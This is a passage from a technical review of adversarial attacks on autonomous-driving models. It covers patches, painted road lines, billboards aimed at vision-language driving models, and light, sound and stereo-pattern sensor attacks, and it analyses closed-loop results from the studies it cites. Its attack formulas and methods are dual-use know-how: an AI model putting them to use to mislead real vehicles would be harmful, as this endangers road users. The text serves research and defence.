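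The formula holds only for gentle manoeuvres. In *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture*, Polack, Altché and colleagues (2018) treat the bicycle model as valid only while the sideways acceleration stays below half the road's friction coefficient times gravity. That limit is about 4.9 m/s² on a dry road with a coefficient of 1, and the manoeuvre in the example requires only 1.4 m/s². On ice with a coefficient of 0.2, the limit is just under 1 m/s², so the same manoeuvre would exceed it. Even at the dry-road limit, a car takes 0.55 seconds, or 11 frames, to move 0.735 metres sideways, so one bad frame can't carry a centred car out of its lane, however wrong the output is.

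### What feedback does to short and lasting errors

Cars don't normally drive without correction. The Stanley controller, which *A Dynamic Motion Planning Framework for Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (2019) adapts for city driving, steers against two quantities: the car's distance from the reference line and the difference between their headings. A simplified version of it might be

correction = −(0.02 × offset in metres + 0.5 × heading error in radians)

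The table applies this rule to the same car at 20 m/s and 20 frames per second. The steering is wrong by 0.01 radians in the attacked frames, starting with the first, and correct in the others.

| Attacked frames | Offset after one second, no correction | Offset with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 0.71 m | settles at 0.50 m |
| Every 4th frame | 0.21 m | settles around 0.13 m |
| Every 11th frame | 0.10 m | settles around 0.05 m |
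| One frame only | 0.07 m | peaks at 0.015 m, then fades |

Feedback almost completely removes the single error. With the lasting error of 0.01 radians, the car settles half a metre off-centre, where the correction is large enough to cancel the error. If the error doubled to 0.02 radians, the car would settle a full metre off-centre, outside its lane.

This example also assumes that the controller knows the car's true offset. In an end-to-end system, the reference line is usually the model's own plan, computed from the attacked images. The low-level controllers in Polack and colleagues' design run 100 times a second, but they only keep the car on the planned path and ignore obstacles, so they will follow the path even if it leads into the next lane.

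*Feasibility of Local Trajectory Planning for Level-2+ Semi-autonomous Driving without Absolute Localization* (2023) suggests how much lasting error a planner can tolerate. In two simulated scenes, the planner remained stable when its measured turn rate was off by 2.29 degrees per second, but at 5.73 degrees per second the car drifted across the lane boundary. The 0.01-radian error above amounts to 4.1 degrees per second, which falls between these two values. The comparison is loose because the fault was in a motion sensor, not in the images.

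A car can also recover too late. Liang and colleagues tested openpilot, a lane-centring system, in a simulator with an adversarial patch on the road. The car moved more than a metre sideways, enough to enter the opposite lane, and returned to its own lane after passing the patch. Part of the system's error handling made the error worse. When openpilot has low confidence in the lane lines, it relies more on a path that the network predicts directly, and the patch had bent that path too.

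### Corrections from outside the camera

Some driving agents can correct themselves with information that a camera attack does not alter. In CARLA, many agents receive GPS target points in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, trained one version of TransFuser with these points and another with plain commands such as "turn right". The first completed 84% of its routes on average, and the second 56%. When the researchers forced the car out of its lane, the model with target points planned a path towards the nearest one, which usually brought the car back to the lane centre.

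Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, found that GPS information can defeat an attack. They placed composited patches in CARLA scenes to make two agents, TCP and NEAT, steer wrongly. Both agents predict waypoints from camera images, but if the waypoints point too far from the next GPS target, a hand-written rule steers towards the target instead. A PID controller then turns the result into a steering command, using the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change.

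On a straight road, the patch made TCP's network aim left into the opposing lane, but the car stayed in its lane until the researchers disabled TCP's rule. On a right-hand bend, NEAT kept turning correctly even with its rule disabled, probably because the PID controller smoothed out the weaker turn the network now predicted. Wong and colleagues calculated that TCP's rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

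Patches designed to stop the car worked on TCP, NEAT and a third agent, Rails. A rule that checks direction gives no protection against a plan that points the right way but doesn't move the car. The steering result also depends on accurate GPS and maps, which CARLA supplies and a real car may lack. The attackers optimised their patches against the network alone, so an attacker who knew the rule's threshold might do better by staying just below it.

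### When the car leaves familiar situations

Most of the models attacked in these studies learned by imitation, from recordings of an expert driver. An expert rarely lets the car drift a metre off-centre or head towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. An attack can push the car into such a position and then stop. The model must then steer using images that are unperturbed but unlike any in its training data.

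A simple formula shows why this matters:

next error = a × current error + new disturbance

Suppose the car's offset from the lane centre is multiplied by a in each frame. If a is 0.9, a disturbance of 1 centimetre per frame builds up to an offset of at most 10 centimetres. If a is 1.1, an offset of 10 centimetres grows past a metre in 25 frames, or 1.25 seconds, with no further disturbance. A driving model may shrink offsets near the lane centre but amplify them farther out. An attacker then only has to push the car far enough out for the offset to start growing, so a limit on the error in one frame doesn't by itself limit the error over a drive.

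*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, for some control tasks, the error of any sufficiently simple imitating policy grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the expert and the system being controlled are both stable. The proof uses specially constructed tasks, so it shows that a car's stability does not guarantee recovery from errors, but it does not show that any particular driving model will fail.

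Training can move the boundary outwards. Jaeger and colleagues added training images from a second camera, which they shifted and rotated at random, and recalculated the correct path for each image. In an improved version of TransFuser, this cut collisions with static objects from 0.55 to 0.10 per kilometre. In CARLA, static objects stand only outside the lanes, so the car had left its lane in each of these collisions.

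Target points can also make a situation worse. If the next one lies far ahead, beyond a bend, a model that heads straight for it cuts the corner. Jaeger and colleagues show both TCP and TransFuser cutting into the opposing lane this way at night, without any attack. An attack would probably work best just before a bend, where steering back towards the target point is itself unsafe.

### Three simulated attacks on two driving agents

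Sahu and colleagues, who also built an attack detector, ran the most detailed closed-loop comparison of attack timing. They drove TransFuser and Interfuser along one 1,130-metre route in dense CARLA traffic at 20 frames per second, and attacked every frame, every 4th frame or every 11th. They tested three attacks, which altered the camera images but not the LiDAR or GPS data: the acoustic blur, simulated electromagnetic interference that adds coloured strips, and a digital perturbation with an l-infinity budget of 4 or 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. They computed the digital perturbation on other models, aiming to fill an object detector's output with ghost objects.

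Without an attack, TransFuser's driving score was 100 and Interfuser's was 74.2. The table gives the scores under attack.

| Attack | TransFuser: every frame | every 4th | every 11th | Interfuser: every frame | every 4th | every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.13 | 18 | 36 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70 |
| Digital, budget 4 | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 42 |
| Digital, budget 8 | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60 | 50 | 35 | 42 |
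| Interference, low | 13.0 | 13.0 | 60 | 70 | 100 | 60 |
| Interference, medium | 69.9 | 100 | 21.6 | 100 | 42 | 70 |
| Interference, high | 0.26 | 100 | 21.6 | 60 | 12.6 | 100 |

Under continuous blur, TransFuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights before getting stuck 65% of the way along the route. Interfuser covered only 9% of the route, and nearly half of that driving was outside its lane. Blur is the only attack whose effect on both agents shrinks steadily as fewer frames are attacked.

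The other rows follow no clear pattern. With a budget of 4, the digital attack harmed TransFuser more when applied to every 4th frame than to every frame, and more than the stronger version did at the same interval. Medium and high interference left TransFuser's score at 100 when they hit every 4th frame, but cut it to 21.6 when they hit only every 11th. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the result depends on whether the distortion covers something important in the picture. They also point out that a slight change in one command alters how the surrounding traffic behaves, and that the simulator has some randomness. The table has one score per setting and no error bars, so readers can't separate these explanations from chance.

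Chance could explain much of this. The route comes from a benchmark of 36, on which Jaeger and colleagues measured an average driving score of 47 for TransFuser without any attack, and 2.45 collisions with vehicles per kilometre. In the six TransFuser runs with every 11th frame attacked, the car had 11 collisions in 6.8 kilometres, or 1.6 per kilometre, which is below that average. This route may be easier than most, but only repeated runs without an attack could show that. Sahu and colleagues' conclusion that attacking about two frames a second can destabilise driving therefore rests on weak evidence. The evidence is stronger for continuous blur, which caused about 15 collisions per kilometre.

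TransFuser plans from a single moment's input, as Chitta and colleagues explain, so the network carries nothing over from an attacked frame to the next clean one. An error can persist only through the car's position and motion, the state of its controller and the reactions of other traffic. A model with a memory of earlier frames could behave quite differently, which is another reason to be cautious about the sparse attacks.

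Under the digital attack, TransFuser hit up to seven objects in a run, but its average distance from the lane centre was between 0.14 and 0.38 metres, compared with 0.23 without an attack. This suggests that the attack did not work mainly by sideways drift. Target points help the car to correct its steering, but it has no comparable guide to when it should brake, and a later correction can't undo a collision. Low speed also limits drift. The expert that TransFuser learned from had a target speed of only 4 m/s, at which a steering error causes a twenty-fifth of the drift that it would cause at 20 m/s. These results therefore give little idea of what the same attacks would do on a motorway.

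### What Interfuser's safety controller may explain

Interfuser withstood the digital attack better than TransFuser. It had at most one collision per run, and its lowest score was 35, compared with 1.1 for TransFuser. Sahu and colleagues credit its safety controller, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe in *Safety-Enhanced Autonomous Driving Using Interpretable Sensor Fusion Transformer*. Interfuser's network predicts a path, a 20-by-20-metre map of nearby objects, and the state of any traffic light. The controller forecasts where the objects will move and works out how far the car can safely travel in the next half second and the next full second. It then picks the highest speed that keeps within both distances, up to 6.5 m/s, and stops the car if the light isn't green.

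In Shao and colleagues' tests without attacks, adding the controller cut red-light violations from 0.10 to 0.02 per kilometre, but it also lowered average route completion from 96% to 89%. This is consistent with a cautious agent that has few collisions but sometimes runs out of time.

The controller limits speed but leaves steering to the predicted path, which may explain why continuous blur could still send Interfuser an average of 5.1 metres from the lane centre. The controller's object map comes from the same network and attacked images, although LiDAR also contributes to it. Shao and colleagues traced 45% of Interfuser's failures in normal driving to objects it had not detected, and an attack that hides an object would exploit the same weakness. None of these studies tested Interfuser under attack with the controller switched off, so the controller's contribution remains a plausible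 guess.

Interfuser's clean run timed out, but 16 of the 18 attacked runs reached the end of the route, three of them with a score of 100. The clean score is therefore a poor baseline for the attacked runs. The perturbations may have prevented some of the needless stops, or the single clean run may have gone badly by chance.

### Stopping, swerving and what open-loop scores miss

Zeng and colleagues tested Adversarial Flow Matching (AFM) in closed loop on SimLingo, using ten CARLA routes that the model completed perfectly without an attack. They compared it with FGSM, PGD and three attacks designed to look natural: DiffAttack, which edits the image through a diffusion model, and PerC-AL and NCF, which change its colours. They injected an attack every ten frames. The table lists each attack's closed-loop results and its open-loop success rate on recorded daytime frames.

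| Attack | Open-loop success rate | Route completed | Routes with car blocked | Off-road rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 95% | 23% | 70% | 16% | 2.4 |
| AFM | 87% | 17% | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| FGSM | 79% | 42% | 70% | 15% | 2.7 |
| PerC-AL | 71% | 11% | 50% | 26% | 1.4 |
| DiffAttack | 60% | 5% | 70% | 19% | 0.6 |
| NCF | 32% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.0 |

The car got furthest along its route under the three attacks with the highest open-loop success rates, though on average it still covered less than half. NCF, the weakest attack in open loop, kept the car from making any progress. The open-loop criteria count only collisions and departures from the road or lane, so an attack that makes the model plan to stay still can go uncounted. In closed loop, the scene barely changes while the car is stationary, so the model may produce the same plan again.

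Zeng and colleagues call this "static freezing" and contrast it with "active hijacking", in which the car makes a dangerous manoeuvre. AFM had by far the highest off-road rate, but it also blocked the car on six of the ten routes, and PGD and FGSM caused more collisions. With ten routes, each route changes the blocking rate by ten percentage points.

It is unclear how long each perturbation lasted. If nine frames in ten were clean, it is hard to see why the car did not move on any route under NCF. Zeng and colleagues describe their method as "temporal persistence", which could mean that each perturbation stayed in place until the next one arrived. The attack would then be almost continuous, and the results would be weak evidence about the effect of altering only occasional frames. Zeng and colleagues also suggest that one altered frame just before a junction could be enough to disrupt the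 plan, but these tests applied perturbations at regular intervals and did not specifically target those moments.

Open-loop tests can also overstate the effect of an attack by counting a wrong output that the rest of the car would have overridden, as happened with TCP. Even closed-loop scores miss differences that matter on a road. Route completion would rate a car that stops in a motorway lane above one that never pulls away and so completes none of its route, even though the first can be hit from behind and the second may harm nobody.

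## Attacks placed in the scene or aimed at the sensor

Most of the attacks described so far edit the camera frames directly. A physical attack on the scene or the sensor reaches the driving model only through a real camera, and much of the computed pattern can get lost on the way.

### What a fixed pattern has to survive

Distance removes the most detail. A flat object w metres wide, seen from z metres away, covers about

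width in pixels = F × w / z

where F is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. For an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view, F is 960. A poster one metre wide then covers 96 pixels at 10 metres and only 32 at 30 metres. If the poster is a pattern of 512 by 512 printed dots, each camera pixel at 30 metres averages 16 × 16 = 256 of them. Independent light and dark dots mostly cancel in that average, and their contrast falls by a factor of √256 = 16. Pixel-by-pixel noise of the kind that PGD produces would almost disappear, while broad shapes would survive.

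Viewing the pattern at an angle also squeezes it, which matters most for marks on the road. Printers reproduce only some colours, and the light on a surface changes with the hour and the weather. That light then passes through the camera, which Kühr (2024) describes as a pipeline with many stages. After the lens and sensor, on-chip processing can remove noise, crop the picture, adjust its contrast and merge several exposures. Noise removal can erase fine patterns, which makes it a particular problem for the attacker.

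A digital attacker can also compute a new perturbation for every frame, whereas a painted pattern stays the same. At 20 m/s and 20 frames per second, the car is one metre closer to the pattern in each frame, and the pattern has to work in many frames because the car can correct a brief error. However, the usual norms don't limit the physical attacker, so certificates for patches limit the patch's area instead.

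### Optimising over random views

The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EoT), which Anish Athalye and colleagues published in 2018. Instead of optimising the pattern for one image, the attacker optimises its average effect over many randomly altered views:

maximise over p: E[D(f(t(x, p)), f(x))], with t drawn at random from T

Here p is the pattern, restricted to what a printer can produce, and x is the scene. The transformation t inserts p into the scene and then varies its position, size, angle, brightness or blur. T is the range of variation that the attacker expects, and D measures how far the model's output moves, as before. Nobody can compute the average over all views exactly, so the attacker draws K of them at each step and uses

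(1/K) × [D(f(t₁(x, p)), f(x)) + … + D(f(t_K(x, p)), f(x))]

Suppose that fine stripes shift the steering 3 degrees to the left when they line up with the camera's pixels, and 3 degrees to the right when they are one pixel off. A broad stripe shifts it 1 degree to the left in both positions. An attack optimised to steer left in a single view would use the fine stripes. EoT would use the broad stripe, because the fine stripes' effect averages to zero over the two positions.

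The method improves the pattern's average effect, so the pattern may still fail from some views. It prepares the pattern only for the variations in T, and the random views do not reflect how the car moves in response to the attack.

### Black lines on a simulated road

A simulator can supply that response. Boloor, He and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, painted black lines on roads in CARLA. Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, extended the work with a better search. Their main target was a true end-to-end model, trained by imitation to turn a camera image, the current speed and a command such as "turn right" into steering, throttle and brake.

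The search could not use gradients, because the effect of a line passes through the simulator's graphics and physics. Boloor and colleagues had to choose a pattern, run the drive and score the result, which took 20 to 40 seconds each time. Two lines with free positions and angles gave 12,960 combinations on a coarse grid. Testing them all at that speed would take one simulator three to six days per scenario, though Boloor and colleagues estimate 45 days.

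Bayesian optimisation needs fewer runs. It fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the results so far. For any untried pattern δ, the model predicts a score and also how uncertain that prediction is. The search then tries the pattern with the greatest expected improvement:

expected improvement = E[max(0, score(δ) − best score so far)]

A pattern can rank highly because the model predicts a good score, or because the search has tried few similar patterns and the score could be high. Boloor and colleagues started with 400 random runs, followed by 600 guided ones. Each run covered a whole approach to the lines, so the score reflected the changing view and the car's reactions.

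The most effective score summed, across frames, the absolute difference between the steering with and without the lines. The table gives the outcomes of the 600 guided runs for each manoeuvre. A run can count under several kinds of failure.

| Manoeuvre | Safe | Entered opposite lane | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | 0% | 100% | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| Left turn | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
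| Straight road | 22.7% | 77.3% | 9.3% | 7.5% |

A guided search keeps trying patterns similar to those that have already worked, which raises the share of successes. These percentages therefore do not give the chance that a given line would cause a crash.

To find out why right turns went so badly, Boloor and colleagues traced the network's strongest internal responses back to the pixels that caused them. On a clean right turn, the network responded mainly to the curve of the double yellow line and steered right, with an output of +0.58. When the painted lines were present, it responded to them instead and steered left (−0.18). This resembled its response on an ordinary left turn, where it reacts to the kerb and steers left (−0.24). They therefore suspect that the network treated the lines as a kerb, though they base this on a close look at one case.

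Driving straight was safer partly because the training data included drives from randomly shifted starting positions, which taught the network to steer back after a deviation. On a right turn, a car that steers left even briefly is already heading out of its lane. The effects were milder on left turns, where the lines sent the car into the opposite lane but never off the road.

The apparent safety of straight driving also depended on how the attacker scored attacks. An earlier version of the search added up the steering angles, and 99% of its straight-road runs were safe. When the car swerved one way and then recovered, the two angles cancelled, so a good attack scored nearly the same as a failed one. Changing the score reduced the share of safe runs to 22.7% against the same network.

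Boloor and colleagues also tried to make the car follow a route of their choice through a junction without any infraction. This was much harder. The success rate was 25.9% for making a right-turning car go straight, 1.4% for making it turn left, and zero for making a car turn left when it should have gone straight. They ran all of these tests in simulation with perfectly flat black lines, so they did not test lines painted on a real road or captured by a real camera.

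### A road patch that bends the detected lane

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) designed a road patch that resembles dirt, accounting for the car's movement during the attack. They targeted one component of openpilot, its lane-detection network. This network finds the lane lines, and separate software turns them into a path and a steering command.

Openpilot also limits how fast the steering can turn, which makes a single bad frame almost harmless. The version tested could change the steering angle by at most 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second. At 72 km/h, even a command of 90 degrees would move the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres before the next frame arrived. Over many frames, each successful attack moves the car and so changes what the camera sees next. If the car moves left, the camera sees more of the left side of the road.

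Sato and colleagues therefore started from a recording of a normal drive and rebuilt it frame by frame. They converted each frame to an overhead view, inserted the patch, and shifted and rotated the picture to match where the attacked car would be. They then converted it back to the camera's view, ran the lane detection and the steering controller, and used a kinematic bicycle model to calculate the car's position in the next frame.

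The controller has steps through which gradients cannot flow, so the attack aims at the planned path just before it:

bend = sum of the path's slope over all its points and all frames

Raising or lowering this sum bends the path in opposite directions. A penalty keeps the marks faint, and they are grey and darker than the real lane lines, which stay visible.

The main test used 40 ten-second clips of real driving, with one attack to each side, which makes 80 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, a common estimate of a driver's reaction time. Depending on how faint the marks were, 97.5% to 100% of attacks succeeded, in 0.9 seconds on average. The patches in this test were 24 to 36 metres long. With shorter ones the attack weakened, but it kept a large lead over two alternatives:

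| Length of patch | Patch built with the motion model | EoT on a single frame | Extra white lane line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 0% | 3% |
| 18 m | 83% | 9% | 14% |
| 24 m | 91% | 21% | 31% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 54% |

The comparison somewhat favours the first column, because the motion model used in designing the patch was also used to evaluate all the attacks. A separate test in a full driving simulator supports the result. The car hit a barrier or an oncoming truck from all 18 starting positions, although the patch in this test was 70 metres long.

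To test the effects of printing and real optics, Sato and colleagues built a 1:12 scale road and patch out of paper and pointed openpilot's own camera at them. The attack was designed to produce a steering angle of 23.4 degrees to the left, and the system computed 24.5 degrees. Without the patch, it computed 0.9 degrees to the right. The angle stayed between 20 and 24 degrees to the left under 12 lighting conditions, from 15 lux (about sunset) to 1,210 lux (similar to an overcast midday). The camera was stationary in these measurements.

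The road test used a Toyota Camry at about 45 km/h and cardboard boxes beside the lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten attacked runs and in none of the ten normal runs. Its automatic emergency braking never activated, and the collision warning sounded in only five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. Sato and colleagues inserted the false lane lines into the software instead of putting a patch on the road. They showed separately that a printed patch can mislead the lane detection and that misled lane detection can cause a collision, but they never tested both steps together on a moving car.

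### Patches against vision-language models

A driving model built on a vision-language model can state its decision in words, so an attacker can aim for a particular sentence. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) did this in CARLA with three camera-only driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. As in their transfer tests, they put patches on a bus shelter and a billboard. The bus shelter patch was meant to make the model recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian on a crossing, and the billboard patch was meant to make it recommend turning right into a concrete barrier.

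The attack is black-box, so it estimates the gradient from queries. At each step it adds small random changes ε to the patch p, subtracts the same changes, and compares the results:

gradient ≈ 1/(Nσ) × Σ [J(p + σεᵢ) − J(p − σεᵢ)] × εᵢ

N is the number of random directions and σ is the size of the changes. J measures how far the model's answer is in meaning from the sentence the attacker wants. With 20 directions and 150 steps, Fernandez and colleagues count about 6,000 queries per patch. They also apply EoT with five random views per candidate, which would bring the total to about 30,000 if each view needs its own query. The views differ by at most five pixels in position and 10% in brightness, much less than they would during a real approach.

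The table gives the share of frames in which each model recommended the unsafe action, and the share in which its description of the crossing mentioned the pedestrian.

| Model | Unsafe advice, no attack | Unsafe advice, crossing | Unsafe advice, highway | Pedestrian mentioned, without and with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 73.1% | 79.2% | 92.3% / 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 71.8% | 75.6% | 89.7% / 34.8% |
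| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 68.4% | 81.7% | 94.6% / 48.2% |

The last row shows that the attack does more than hide the pedestrian. LeapVAD mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of the attacked frames but gave unsafe advice in 68.4%. These shares add up to 116.6%, so it did both in at least 16.6% of the frames. A safety check that tests only whether the model mentions the pedestrian would pass those frames.

Fernandez and colleagues also report that the unsafe advice lasted for an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames, spaced half a second apart, long enough to defeat a filter that requires a few frames to agree. But the highway figures don't fit together well. At 85 km/h the car covers the last 80 metres before the billboard in 3.4 seconds, or about eight frames. LeapVAD's 81.7% success rate would give about 6.5 successes in that time, fewer than its reported average run of 7.8.

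The baseline is also scenes without an attack rather than scenes showing a random pattern of the same size, so any large, strange poster might produce some of the effect.

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *PhysPatch*, optimised the position, shape and content of a patch together. They tested general-purpose multimodal models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, none of which was part of an actual car, and deliberately left out models built for driving. They asked each model which object would most influence the car's next decision, and tried to make it report a stop sign that wasn't there.

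PhysPatch is a transfer attack. It uses several openly available image encoders as substitutes and makes the patched image resemble, in their internal features, a picture that contains a stop sign:

loss = Σ (1 − similarity of overall features) + η × Σ (1 − similarity of local features)

The sums run over the encoders, and η balances the two parts. EoT then makes the patch less sensitive to changes in the view. On 992 images from nuScenes, the attack succeeded 40.3% of the time with GPT-4o, 38.4% with LLaVA and 14.5% with Claude Sonnet 4. The best earlier attack already achieved most of this success, with rates of 34.3%, 30.9% and 13.4%. Replacing the optimised shape with a plain square lowered the GPT-4o success rate only from 40.3% to 37.9%.

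The main test gives only weak support for calling the patch "physically realisable". Guo and colleagues composited it into recorded images, where it covered about 1% of the picture and changed each pixel value by no more than 16 out of 255. Ordinary errors in printing and lighting could easily exceed that. A smaller case study used ten real road scenes, and the published example shows a model reporting the false stop sign. The models attacked date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about newer models.

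### Sound, radio waves and flickering light

Some attacks exploit the way a sensor forms its image and need no object in the scene. Sound at a suitable frequency, for example, can disturb the motion sensor that an image stabiliser uses to compensate for shaking. The stabiliser then corrects for movement that never happened and blurs an otherwise sharp image. Electromagnetic interference induces unwanted voltages in the camera's electronics and can corrupt parts of the image on their way to the processor.

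The CARLA tests by Sahu and colleagues did target end-to-end models, but they simulated both effects by editing the camera images. The tests therefore don't show whether an attacker could produce that much distortion in a moving car's camera.

Flickering light can exploit the rolling shutter, which many cameras use to read an image row by row. A light that flickers faster than people can see may be on for some rows and off for others, leaving stripes in the image that people at the roadside don't see. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, used LEDs to put such stripes on traffic signs. The attack again targeted a single component, in this case sign recognition.

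### Repeating patterns that mislead stereo depth

A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions and measures how far each point has shifted between them. This shift, the disparity, gives the distance:

distance = F × B / disparity

where B is the gap between the two lenses. On a pattern that repeats, software can match a stripe in one picture with the neighbouring stripe in the other. Suppose F × B is 120, with distances in metres and disparities in pixels. An object 10 metres away then has a disparity of 12 pixels. If the stripes repeat every 4 pixels, a match that is off by one stripe gives 8 or 16 pixels, and the object appears to be 15 or 7.5 metres away. The error is larger in the far direction because distance is inversely proportional to disparity.

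*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that exploits this old weakness of stereo matching and needs no machine learning. The attack worked on two classical matching algorithms, and three neural networks for depth estimation had a similar weakness. On the ZED2, a commercial camera, it could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

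According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it appear closer than it was. They tested the attack with a real vehicle and sensors at a controlled facility, where half a second of it triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous-driving framework. Separate tests in the CARLA simulator covered speeds of up to 40 km/h.

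This is stronger physical evidence than the painted lines or the billboards, because real light passed through a real camera and led to a braking response. However, the attack targeted stereo matching, which is one component of a driving system, rather than an end-to-end model. A model such as PilotNet, which steers from a single front camera, has no stereo matching to mislead, and the experiment doesn't show how an end-to-end model with several cameras would respond. Regularly spaced objects such as fence posts can also cause the same error without an attacker.

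Other attacks on stereo depth need more preparation or stronger light. *DoubleStar* (2021) shone bright beams into the cameras, and the software matched the beams and their lens flare between the two pictures as if they were a nearby obstacle. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) optimised a texture that covers a whole object and makes the object's estimated depth blend into the background. Its tests included real stereo recordings, and in a complete perception system the texture caused missed obstacles and faulty planned paths.

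### Pulsed light against cameras that merge exposures

Many cameras cope with scenes that are both bright and dark by taking several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merging them. This is a form of high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, and it assumes that the light stays steady in the meantime. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, used pulsed light to break that assumption. If Xᵢ is the light that exposure i would normally collect, the camera computes

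merged image = H(X₁ + Q₁, X₂ + Q₂, …, Xₙ + Qₙ)

where H is the manufacturer's merging software and Qᵢ is the added light. Qᵢ grows with the time for which the pulses overlap exposure i. One published camera design uses exposures of about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds, so the longest has far more chance of catching a pulse than the shortest. The software then has to merge exposures that disagree about how bright the scene is.

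Compared with steady light of the same measured brightness, the pulses darkened half of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and a third of those from a home security camera by at least 80%. Several other cameras produced brighter frames instead. With one camera that wasn't using HDR, 27% of frames darkened by at least half, but hardly any by 80%. Merging exposures therefore seems to make the worst failures more likely, but some of the disturbance has other causes.

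Domeke and colleagues also aimed the light at a comma 3X, the device that runs openpilot, in a parked car. In 23 of 100 frames, the part of the image showing a traffic cone became at least 50% darker, although in most frames it became brighter. A speed-limit sign and a pedestrian never darkened that much and were affected by glare instead. When an object stood ahead, openpilot's display showed a red, blocked path without the pulses and no path with them.

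This attack also targeted a component, the camera. Domeke and colleagues could not see openpilot's internal state, so they do not say which part of the system caused the missing path. The car was parked, so they could not test whether it would have braked or steered wrongly. The light was only three metres from the camera. In their simulations, the effect fell sharply beyond about 10 metres and stayed below 8% in daylight. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 10 metres in 0.7 seconds, so a fixed roadside light would have little time to work, even at night.

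## How much of an attack survives from pixels to the road

Researchers can test an attack on a driving model at seven levels of realism, from changing numbers in a computer file to driving a commercial car past a printed sign. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, a survey of more than 100 studies, describe what happens to a pattern δ on the way to the model:

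image that the model receives = x + R(M(δ), c)

M stands for manufacturing, such as printing, and R for re-sampling by a camera under conditions c. A digital attack skips both steps. The formula ends at the model's input, so it leaves out everything the car does afterwards.

| Step | What it adds | Attacks on end-to-end models |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel change | The model's sensitivity to small changes | Many, including DERAIL |
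| Composited patch | A limited area, attached to an object | DERAIL's patch |
| Pattern rendered in a simulator | Changing perspective and a car that reacts | Black lines on roads in CARLA |
| Printed pattern before a real camera | Ink, light, lens and image processing | Billboards, with no car under the model's control |
| Small test vehicle | Real motors, friction and delays | Pixel changes made in software, and projected lane lines |
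| Full-size car in motion | Road speeds and the weight of a real car | Only components, in the tests described below |
| Commercial system | An unknown model inside the maker's own software | Only components, in the tests described below |

The billboards come from DeepBillboard, which *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021) describes as the first attempt to attack end-to-end driving models with patches. The network in DeepBillboard computed steering angles for images but did not steer a car.

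Most work on whole vehicles is tested only in simulation. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for papers published between 2017 and January 2024. From 9,748 results, they kept 21 that attacked a learned model and reported a failure of the vehicle. They count seven of these as attacks on end-to-end models, but one targets drones, one plants malicious training data, and one, the road patch of Sato and colleagues, attacks a single component. The other four predate planners such as DiffusionDrive.

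### From pixel changes to a pasted patch

DERAIL gives the most direct measure of the first loss, because Bouzidi and colleagues attacked the same four planners both ways. For each planner, they optimised a single patch of 256 by 256 pixels to work in all scenes, then pasted it onto a nearby vehicle, covering half of the vehicle's bounding box. They call this a physical attack, but they did not print the patch.

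The table gives the share of scenes with an at-fault collision. The last column is the increase caused by the patch divided by the increase caused by pixel changes.

| Planner | Pixel changes: before / after | Patch: none / random / DERAIL | Share of the increase that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% / 38.4% | 1.3% / 2.2% / 13.6% | 33% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% / 50.7% | 9.3% / 9.2% / 10.7% | 3% |
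| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% / 45.0% | 2.6% / 2.6% / 9.1% | 18% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% / 25.8% | 0.7% / 0.7% / 2.9% | 12% |

These shares are rough because the two tests used different sets of scenes. Without any attack, GTRS-Dense collided in 7.9% of the scenes in one set and 0.7% in the other.

Bouzidi and colleagues attribute the loss to using one fixed patch everywhere, whereas they computed the pixel changes separately for each frame. That can hardly be the main reason for GTRS-DP. In a separate test, a fixed pixel perturbation lowered its score by 75.6%, but the patch lowered it by only 2.9%. The patch's small area and changing position are more likely causes, or the optimisation may have failed to find a good pattern.

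The attack success rates are again misleading. Any fall in the score counts as a success, so even random patches succeeded 42% to 55% of the time, compared with 51% to 69% for DERAIL's optimised patch. On GTRS-Aug the two rates differed by three percentage points, which would be two drives if the test covered 67, as the percentages suggest. Yet the optimised patch more than tripled that planner's collision rate, while the random one left it unchanged.

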